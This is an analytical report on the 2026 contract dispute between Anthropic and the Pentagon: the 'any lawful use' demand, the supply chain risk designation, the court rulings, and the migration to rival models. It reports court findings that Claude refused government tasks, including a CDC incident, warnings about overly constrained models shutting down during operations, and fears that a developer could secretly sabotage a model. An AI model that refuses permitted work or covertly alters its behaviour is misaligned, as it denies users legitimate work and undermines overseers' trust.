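In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic must first remove all its restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. The term would also cover the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

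This partial retreat is the best evidence in the dispute that the Pentagon gained some leverage from its purchases. The court found no sign that anyone in government had yet raised a supply chain risk, so Anthropic seems to have made these concessions for the sake of the Pentagon's business. Anthropic may not have given up much. The ruling doesn't list the restrictions it dropped, and the company had been loosening its rules for defense customers anyway.

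On January 9, 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered in a memorandum that the "any lawful use" term go into every Pentagon contract for AI services. One heading read "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The memorandum made it harder for the Pentagon to compromise, because an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted a public order and encouraged other developers to ask for the same. Anthropic had also made compromise harder for itself by describing the limits as part of the reason the company existed. In Muthoo's account, conflicting public commitments like these can end in stalemate.

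The private talks stayed polite. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December to early March.

### Each side's case

Anthropic based its refusal partly on Claude's reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that the model was not yet dependable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that, in surveillance, it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law was not enough. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

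The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. As an example, Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

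Michael also worried that a supplier that disapproved of the military's work might hide a flaw in a future version of its AI model, because nobody can fully inspect a large one. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, makes a milder version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

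A commander who might have to phone a company for permission has good reason to want another supplier. But that doesn't explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency or an aircraft maker's civilian business should stop using Claude. Anthropic's argument from reliability is stronger for weapons than for surveillance, because on surveillance it was partly objecting to what the law allows, and better models would not settle that policy disagreement.

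### The ultimatum and the February 27 orders

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If the company refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Or the government might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

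On February 26 Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and the ban on contractors' business with Anthropic.

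The paperwork for the supply chain risk designation came afterwards. Such a designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it excludes the supplier from specified contracts. Michael's four-page memo setting out the risk is dated March 2. Hegseth signed designations under two laws on March 3, and Anthropic learned of them on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

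The email makes more sense if the Pentagon still wanted Claude and was using the designation, at least in part, to make refusing its terms more damaging. It is hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The two sides did not reach an agreement after the email.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. It resisted without trying to leave the market. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026), the company said its focus remained on working productively with the government.

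### Three layers of pressure

The Pentagon's simplest threat was to stop buying from Anthropic. Anthropic had little to fear from this, since its main agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Amodei repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems if the two sides could not agree. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but invoked a rarely used security law instead. The government later argued that ordinary channels would not have dealt with the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor, although Michael's memo does not mention this problem.

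A private buyer could also have barred its suppliers from using Claude in their work for it, but it could not have issued an official finding that Claude endangers national security. Other customers may take such a finding as a warning.

The ban across all agencies included an instruction to stop buying, which was a purchasing decision like GSA's delisting of Claude, and a threat of criminal consequences, which was an exercise of sovereign power. The president may also have had less freedom than a company's chief executive would have. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, noted that the first of Hegseth's two laws covers only the Pentagon's procurement, so a ban across the government needed another legal basis. Anthropic expected all its public-sector customers to bring in more than $500 million a year, so the ban put several times as much revenue at risk as the Pentagon agreement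 alone.

The order to contractors is the hardest to classify. It covered all their business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense. The Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, and the district court observed that the Pentagon could enforce the order by quietly denying future contracts to companies that disobeyed. That would be purchasing leverage over the contractors, and it would not depend on the Pentagon's small purchases from Anthropic.

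Very few private customers could make such a threat, because none buys from so many large companies. Hegseth also issued it as an order, effective immediately, and the government later conceded that no statute authorized it. Read literally, the order covered Anthropic's suppliers as well as its customers. Amazon and Google both hold Pentagon cloud contracts. They also rent Anthropic the computing power it needs to train and run its models, so losing them would have threatened its survival.

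| Measure | Could a private customer do it? | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon stops buying Claude | Yes | Still allowed |
| The Pentagon bars Claude from contractors' military work | Yes, but without the official finding | One designation set aside, the other upheld |
| All federal agencies stop using Claude | Partly, but without the threat of prosecution | Set aside |
| Military contractors stop all business with Anthropic | Partly, by threatening to drop them | Set aside |

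### The August ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. One question was whether the government had acted as a buyer or as a sovereign. The First Amendment protects contractors who criticize the government, but courts give the government more leeway when it manages its own contracts. Lin held that these measures were an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power". They went far beyond ending a contract, since the government permanently shut Anthropic out of federal work and told private companies to boycott it.

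Lin also concluded that the government wanted the measures to make an example of Anthropic, and that the example could only have been meant for other AI companies and defense contractors. Influencing how a whole industry behaves is closer to regulation than to purchasing. On this reading, the Pentagon might have gained from the dispute even if Anthropic never gave in.

The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose its supplier. Under the terms of the March injunction, the Pentagon already did not have to use Anthropic's products and could move to other developers by lawful means. A government that wants different terms can therefore still threaten to switch suppliers.

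The government has less freedom as a buyer than a private company in one respect. A retailer can drop a supplier for criticizing it in the press, but the government generally can't end a contract to punish speech on a public issue. Lin found that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient rules for contract decisions. When she asked whether the government could cancel a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

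The ruling also raises the question of whether the threat gave Anthropic a reason to comply. A threat works as leverage only if giving in would stop it. Government lawyers said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the term on February 27 would not have prevented the designation. But Hegseth's ultimatum was clearly conditional, so Anthropic probably believed at the time that signing would prevent it.

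### The September ruling

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals ruled 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law allows an agency to refuse contracts with a supplier and to bar subcontractors from using that supplier in work for the agency. It does not cover the rest of a contractor's business.

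The 2010 law in Lin's case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin read it as aimed at covert acts such as hacking. The 2018 law instead covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. In its opinion, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority warned of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

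One weakness in this reasoning is that the Pentagon had demanded a change to the contract, and signing would not by itself have altered how the model was trained. The one such incident that Lin's ruling describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But the military can't always wait for a fix, and a contract that forbids certain uses gives it some reason to wonder how the model will behave near those limits.

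The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), emphasized that Anthropic had argued publicly for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it. The Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025, kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted only when Anthropic finally refused the term. Lin pointed to the orders, which attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology, and to Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's statements to the press.

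The government may have had both motives. If the majority is right, the government punished Anthropic for refusing a term, which is an attempt at leverage over the contract. If Lin is right, it was also trying to discourage public criticism. The majority's view fits the sequence of events better, but it doesn't explain why the punishment went so far beyond military contracts. The appeals court didn't have to explain this because it was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

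Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Reason reports that she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion and so did not reach the free speech question. This is consistent with her remark at the May hearing, reported by Law & Crime, that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" on Anthropic's part. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, states that she argued Anthropic did meet the law's definition of a risk. The summary probably omits a "not", since that view would have supported the majority.

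The decision makes it riskier for other suppliers to refuse a term that the Pentagon considers essential. A developer that could previously expect at worst to lose the contract may now also lose its place in other companies' military products and be officially labeled a security risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens the definition of a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA is a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, so its members have an interest in a narrow definition.

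The ruling may not last, because Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their decision when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample for predicting what the court will do.

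### Losses and gains after the refusal

Anthropic's executives had warned the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The losses the court recorded before the injunction were much smaller. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The agency that maintains US nuclear weapons ordered work using Claude to stop. Trade associations told the court that their members' contracts had ended and partnerships had been frozen, but Lin's ruling includes no figures for these.

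Many more customers were worried than are known to have left. More than a hundred businesses asked Anthropic about the measures, and defense contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, often with the aim of ending it. Law firms advised clients who worked for the Pentagon to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions in lost business. But the company's sworn figure was a forecast, and Lin's ruling does not record actual losses near that scale.

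Anthropic also gained from refusing. Downloads of Claude surged, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company in the appeals court, as did 149 former judges and a group of former service secretaries and retired officers. Such support can help a company keep and recruit staff, even if it brings in no revenue directly.

It is hard to say how much revenue the refusal brought in. Anthropic's run rate rose by about a third between February and early March, but it was already growing quickly, and new coding and business products could explain much of the increase.

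Revenue kept growing through the third quarter, and on November 19 Anthropic went public in the largest initial offering on record, raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the first day of trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The offering came less than two months after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion, and Anthropic had listed the dispute as a risk in its prospectus. Investors evidently thought the company could do very well without military contracts, though some may also have expected it to win the rehearing or settle.

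### Whether the injunction prevented the damage

Lin warned against using Anthropic's later growth to judge the harm, because most of that growth came after she had suspended the measures. Her objection is fair for the two broadest orders, which were in force for only 27 days. Few large companies could have replaced an AI supplier in that time, and many would have waited for the court to rule.

That objection is weaker for the exclusion from military work. On April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, so the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its contracts throughout the period of rapid growth. The judges said Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled while the exclusion was in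 force, which suggests that losing the Pentagon as a customer does little damage to a company of its size.

Even this test is imperfect. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days from March 5 to remove Claude, so some military revenue may have continued until September. Accounts also differ on how much business Anthropic had lost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, but the government argued in the California case that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. Still, Anthropic's existing and expected Pentagon business was worth only a little over $150 million a year, so losing all of it would barely have changed the total.

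The contractor ban could have cost Anthropic far more revenue. If it had removed $5 billion a year from the company's $19 billion run rate in March, the loss would have been 26%. The $5 billion is an assumption, because Anthropic gave only "multiple billions" in its sworn estimate. If customers who depended on the Pentagon still made up the same share of sales in the third quarter, the loss would have been about $18 billion a year, leaving annualized revenue at around $50 billion instead of $67 billion. Revenue would still have been more than double the March figure, but the loss would have been nearly 180 times the yearly ceiling of the Pentagon agreement.

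The real loss might have been smaller, because the ban had no legal basis and the Pentagon might have stopped enforcing it. Its formal letter to Anthropic was already much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. But companies are often more cautious than the law requires. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers at Blank Rome for Law360, suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely, although the ruling covers only their work for the Pentagon. If a narrow exclusion can prompt that advice, an order to end all dealings would probably have driven away many customers within a few months.

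Two things therefore seem to have kept the damage small. The Pentagon's own purchases were too small to matter much, and the injunction stopped the government from using its power over other companies before most of them had acted. Without the injunction, Anthropic would have been under much greater pressure to settle, especially if its cloud providers had begun to doubt whether they could keep serving it.

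When Anthropic refused on February 26, it could not count on a court to help. Hegseth had told the company two days earlier that it would lose its business with the Pentagon's partners as well as with the government. Its leaders may have expected to win in court, doubted that the government would carry out such a broad threat, or cared enough about the two limits to risk billions of dollars. The public record doesn't show which of these mattered most.

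## How hard it was for the Pentagon to replace Claude

The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude, roughly a month longer than Pete Hegseth first allowed. It relied on the model during a war in that time. Some contractors expected to spend at least six months rebuilding their products. By October 2026, models from OpenAI, xAI and Google had replaced Claude, apparently without serious harm to military operations. During the same months, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newer Mythos model, which the company had first offered for defensive cybersecurity.

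### Why one model can't simply replace another

A developer needs the government's approval before it can do classified work, and Anthropic's 18 months of vetting gave it a head start over any rival that had not begun. In June 2025, Claude also received cloud security approvals for the most sensitive unclassified work. Each new version must still pass its own tests. According to the Northern District of California's August ruling, cloud providers and the Pentagon test the model with prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and other models.

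Anthropic can't patch an installed copy of Claude like ordinary software, so an upgrade means training a new model and repeating the tests. This slows improvements. But Anthropic also could not shut down the installed copies, which helped the Pentagon leave because it could keep using them while it prepared replacements. A buyer's threat to walk away is much less believable if it would lose service the day talks failed.

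The work people have built around a model also makes it harder to replace. Analysts and programmers adjust their instructions by trial and error until one model gives usable answers. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions or return results in a format that the next program can't read, so somebody has to check each task again. Staff habits also slow the change, as with the $1 chat assistants, although much of what people know about using AI probably carries over. The Pentagon also needed Palantir's help to replace Claude inside the Maven Smart System.

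The Pentagon signed agreements with four developers in July 2025, which should have kept it from depending on any one of them. But in March 2026 Anthropic was still the only company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The other three agreements were therefore of little immediate use for replacing Claude on those systems.

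### The removal, March to October 2026

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth allows six months for the transition, until August 27 |
| March 6 | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders removal within 180 days, by September 2 |
| April 2 | The same official issues a new order, moving the deadline to September 29 |
| June 15 | The Pentagon says it has moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows |
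| September 10 | A senior official says about 90% of the classified work has moved |
| October 5 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Alper (2026) reports in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told officials to start the ramp-down with systems for critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defense. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. An office requesting one had to submit a risk management plan.

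Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran. A person familiar with the work told CBS News that Claude mainly summarized large numbers of intelligence reports and looked for patterns in them. On March 17, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Pentagon's Anthropic tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By that estimate, the Pentagon would depend on Claude in wartime for at least seven weeks after Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk.

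The later deadline had legal and bureaucratic causes as well as technical ones. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that Davies' two orders were almost identical, except that the second no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A week before the second order, Judge Lin suspended one of the designations but left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. Davies may therefore have reissued the order so that it would stand as an ordinary purchasing decision.

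The Air Force then took until May 21 to issue its own version, which was less than a page long. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on the BBC's report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

The last systems seem to have been the hardest to move. The Pentagon moved two-thirds of its work in the 108 days after Hegseth's announcement, but needed another 87 days to reach 90%. The two-thirds and 90% figures may not measure quite the same thing, since the first covered "AI workflows" and the second covered classified systems.

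Officials were pleased with the replacements. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

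Both men had an interest in saying this. Michael had led the break with Anthropic, and Sankar's company sells a platform that lets customers switch models. Neither gave test results. Maven's users were probably comparing new versions of ChatGPT with an older Claude, because the Pentagon had little reason to approve new Anthropic models while it was removing the old ones.

Even so, a major failure would have been hard to hide from so many users. Sankar also said that AI lets one person plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, a job that once took 50 people two weeks. Even if he exaggerated, losing AI altogether would have hurt the Pentagon far more than switching from Claude to a model of similar quality.

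One US official told Vincent that tasks that took four hours on government systems could take 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. But the official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect AI to their inboxes, and putting Claude back would not remove those limits.

The September and October accounts don't mention any exemptions still in force. The Pentagon may have needed few or none, though it might not disclose one for classified work. Anthropic is still seeking a rehearing in the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A win could let contractors use Claude in military work again, but would not by itself require the Pentagon to reinstall it.

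### What the removal cost contractors

Within days of Hegseth's announcement, ten defense start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defense work and begun replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. An investor at J2 said that companies with large defense contracts interpreted the requirements very strictly.

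Larger suppliers said Claude was much harder to replace. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade associations told the appeals court that their members used Claude to write code, test products and find security flaws. They said many members had found no viable substitute for some of these tasks, and that in some cases replacing Claude and regaining the same level of security would take at least six months.

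Code that Claude has already written is especially hard to remove. Once contractors have combined it with other code, they can't separate it cleanly, and often they can't tell which parts Claude helped write. A company may also use Claude without knowing it, through a supplier's product.

*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department told the California court that one designation would not stop contractors from using Claude as a general tool to write military software. Lin suspended that designation, but the other is still in force. According to the trade associations, it covers anything a contractor uses in performing a contract to which the Pentagon applies the designation.

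Contractors also had less time than the Pentagon gave itself. On July 9 the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to report all their uses of Anthropic's products by August 1 and to remove the products by September 1. A company that first heard of the requirement from this notice had 54 days, compared with the Pentagon's 180. The trade associations said some contractors had only days or weeks to begin complying.

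The associations supported Anthropic in court, so they had reason to emphasize the burden, and they gave no dollar total. Figma, a design software company, had to be more careful because it was informing its own investors. In May it disclosed that it had built AI features for federal customers on Claude. It warned that its government sales could suffer if the government barred Anthropic and Figma could not find a suitable replacement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026).

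These costs could exceed the value of the Pentagon's own agreement with Anthropic. If 500 contractors each spent $500,000 on lawyers, engineers and testing, for example, the total would be $250 million, compared with the agreement's $200 million ceiling. The contractors would pay first, although the Pentagon might later bear some of the cost through higher prices or contract changes.

The difficulty of switching did little to restrain the Pentagon, because other companies bore much of the cost. It probably helped Anthropic more by discouraging contractors from dropping Claude in their civilian work, where they could still legally use it.

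### The government's interest in Mythos

On April 7, a month after Davies' first order, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. It later gave government partners access and paid to help secure critical software, at no cost to national security customers.

Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together on Mythos. Anthropic described the talks as "productive and constructive". Around the same time, news reports cited in the Northern District of California's ruling said that the White House budget office was setting up protocols for agencies to use the model, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it.

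The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it was reportedly adopting an Anthropic model while under orders to remove the company's products. The Pentagon had until September to comply, but adopting a new product is hard to reconcile with a removal order. President Trump wrote in February, "We don't need it, we don't want it". By April 21 he was calling a deal with the Pentagon "possible", according to a CNBC report that the trade associations cited.

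The White House was slower to settle its policy. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that agencies were eager for Mythos but still had no guidance on using it.

Several agencies wanted something Anthropic had, which weakened the government's threat never to do business with the company again. Their demand also damaged the government's legal case, because Lin asked why officials would discuss sensitive projects with a company they considered a possible saboteur. But it did not get Claude back into the Pentagon, which finished removing Anthropic's other models and defended the exclusion in court.

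One possible reason is that Anthropic did not try to trade access to Mythos for an end to the designation. The public record shows no such offer. Withholding a security tool would have supported Michael's argument that the company might let the military down, and it could have revived Hegseth's threat to compel supply under the Defense Production Act. Even a developer with the only product of its kind may be unable to threaten to withhold it.

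The government was also divided. The security staff who wanted Mythos had no authority to withdraw the "any lawful use" term, which other officials had demanded. Anthropic might have gained more if the same person had been responsible for both decisions.

### Buying from several suppliers

Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake whether or not the Pentagon fell out with the developer, because the developer might have fallen behind its rivals. In June the department announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*).

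The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, xAI and Google (the next section covers their terms), as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Developers of open-weight models publish the model files, so the Pentagon can run its own copies, which nobody can later withdraw. Sankar said that people building AI applications choose which model to use.

Having a rival's model already on the same network makes the Pentagon's threats to leave a supplier more believable, because moving a task may take days or weeks of testing instead of a months-long migration. The Pentagon can also use different models for different jobs, such as a faster one when time is short.

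For the Pentagon, the main drawback of being able to switch models is repeated work. If four developers each release a new model every three months, for example, the Pentagon has to test 16 models a year instead of the four it would test from a single developer. Teams that want to be able to switch must also check that their instructions and tools work with more than one model.

A platform that makes models interchangeable can itself become difficult to replace. The Pentagon now switches between models through Palantir's Maven, so it has reduced its dependence on Anthropic but not on Palantir. Having several suppliers also doesn't help when only one has a model that can do the job. Some agencies seem to have believed in April that this was true of Mythos.

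### How long a lead has to last

An agency that rejects a leading developer's terms can wait for a rival to catch up. It then has to install the rival's model, and it may have to wait longer if the rival is still going through vetting. Since a rival can improve its model and seek approval at the same time, the delay is roughly:

*months without the capability = the longer of catch-up time and approval time + installation time*

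Suppose the capability is worth $5 million a month to an agency, rivals need three months to match it, and installation takes one month. If a rival is already approved, the agency waits four months and loses $20 million. If every rival must spend 18 months in vetting, and matches the capability during that time, the agency waits 19 months and loses $95 million. The approval process accounts for the extra $75 million, so being the only approved supplier can protect a developer far better than a short technical lead.

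If the disputed contract term is worth $30 million to the agency, it should give way only when waiting would cost more than that. With an approved rival, the lead would have to last more than five months:

*$30 million ÷ $5 million a month − 1 month for installation = 5 months*

During a war or a wave of cyberattacks, the same capability might be worth $30 million a month. Even if a rival were equally good, the month needed to install it would cost as much as the term is worth, so almost any lead would be enough.

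The evidence suggests that many leads are shorter than five months. Michael said the leading model changes "every month", or perhaps every week, though he wanted to show the Pentagon could manage without Anthropic. A little over six months after the ban, he reported that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT, and they had switched well before then.

Rivals may have caught up with some of Anthropic's cybersecurity abilities even faster. In June, about ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, Amazon researchers reportedly got the company's new Fable 5 model to reveal information about software flaws. Anthropic replied that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, Roytburg reports. Anthropic was arguing against an export order at the time, so it had reason to play down its lead. It also called the flaws minor, so finding them does not show that a rival had matched everything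 Mythos could do.

A lead of two or three months is also short for the government. The Air Force took seven weeks just to pass along Davies' second order. Unless it faces an emergency, an agency this slow may not notice much difference between buying the best model now and buying an equally good one next quarter.

The Pentagon also seems to have valued the "any lawful use" term very highly, since it accepted a seven-month migration during a war rather than give it up. To change the Pentagon's mind, Anthropic would probably have needed a lead of at least a year in something the military urgently wanted. Anthropic's position was strongest in early 2026, when Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks, but the Pentagon has since installed several others.

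## The AI developers that accepted the Pentagon's terms

By May 1, 2026, eight companies had agreed to let the Pentagon use their products on classified networks for any lawful purpose. OpenAI signed on February 27, hours after Pete Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, and got some limits into its contract. Google signed two months later and seems to have got fewer limits. Only excerpts of OpenAI's agreement and a few phrases of Google's are public.

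### What OpenAI accepted

The main term in OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company still has three "red lines": the Pentagon may not use the models for mass surveillance of Americans, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. To enforce them, OpenAI relies on the contract's wording, existing law, its own technical safeguards and staff with security clearances.

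The contract wording is narrower than the red lines. It bars a model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". US Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

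OpenAI says the contract fixes these laws and policies as they stand today, so loosening them later would not expand what the Pentagon may do. But in the wording OpenAI published, only the weapons directive is dated. The Intercept (2026) asked for more of the text and received links to Altman's earlier statements.

Tillipman thinks OpenAI's agreement differs from Anthropic's position mainly in who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI accepted limits defined by law and Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon interprets first. If OpenAI disagreed with the Pentagon's interpretation, it would probably have to contest the disputed use after it had happened. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract over a violation, but that may not work in practice. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers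 to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

The technical safeguards could be stronger. OpenAI says it will provide its models only through the cloud and keep "full discretion" over its "safety stack", which includes classifiers (programs that detect particular kinds of request). It won't install models on devices such as drones, and argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI seems too confident about this, since a drone with a working data link could take instructions from a model in a data center.

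Contract papers dated February 27 confirm part of this account. Biddle reports that they provide for OpenAI engineers to work alongside the military, including at combatant commands. They also contain a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. It might set out the controls OpenAI describes or restrict them.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, it has more practical control than Anthropic had, because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut its model down. This is odd, given that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto. Tillipman explains it by arguing that OpenAI's structure removed the risk of a supplier disabling the model during an operation, but she notes that the published text leaves unclear what happens if the safety stack blocks a lawful request. In a January memorandum, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage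 policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

OpenAI may have won one concession before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic reached its peak. OpenAI says it rejected the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" and that the Pentagon removed the phrase. The record is confusing. Biddle reports that OpenAI and the government signed a document on February 6 accepting the version of the contract containing the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that this version was final, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

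### The March revision on surveillance

Critics quickly objected that the first agreement left room for mass surveillance. The agreement barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only "as consistent with" a list of existing laws. Anthropic had already refused to rely on existing law alone.

On March 2 OpenAI announced new wording that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers. This is probably the most useful addition, because the Pentagon regularly acquires vast datasets of this kind, according to Warren's letter. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

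Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman approached the Pentagon's Emil Michael about the change after the public backlash, and that by March 3 the two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy". Tillipman also attributes the revision to public pressure rather than formal legal review.

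The word "intentionally" weakens the new clause. An analyst might ask a model to study a foreign network and receive profiles of Americans who appear in the data. The Pentagon could call those profiles incidental, and it is unclear from the published wording whether producing them would count as surveillance. The announced revision also left the clause on autonomous weapons unchanged.

### What xAI, Google and the other companies accepted

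xAI was the first to agree to classified use for all lawful purposes. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the agreement on February 23, four days before OpenAI signed. A senior US official, Jeremy Lewin, later said that both companies' contracts refer to existing legal authorities and include "mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms". He called this the same compromise that Anthropic had rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Nobody has published xAI's text, so it is impossible to check whether its mechanisms resemble OpenAI's.

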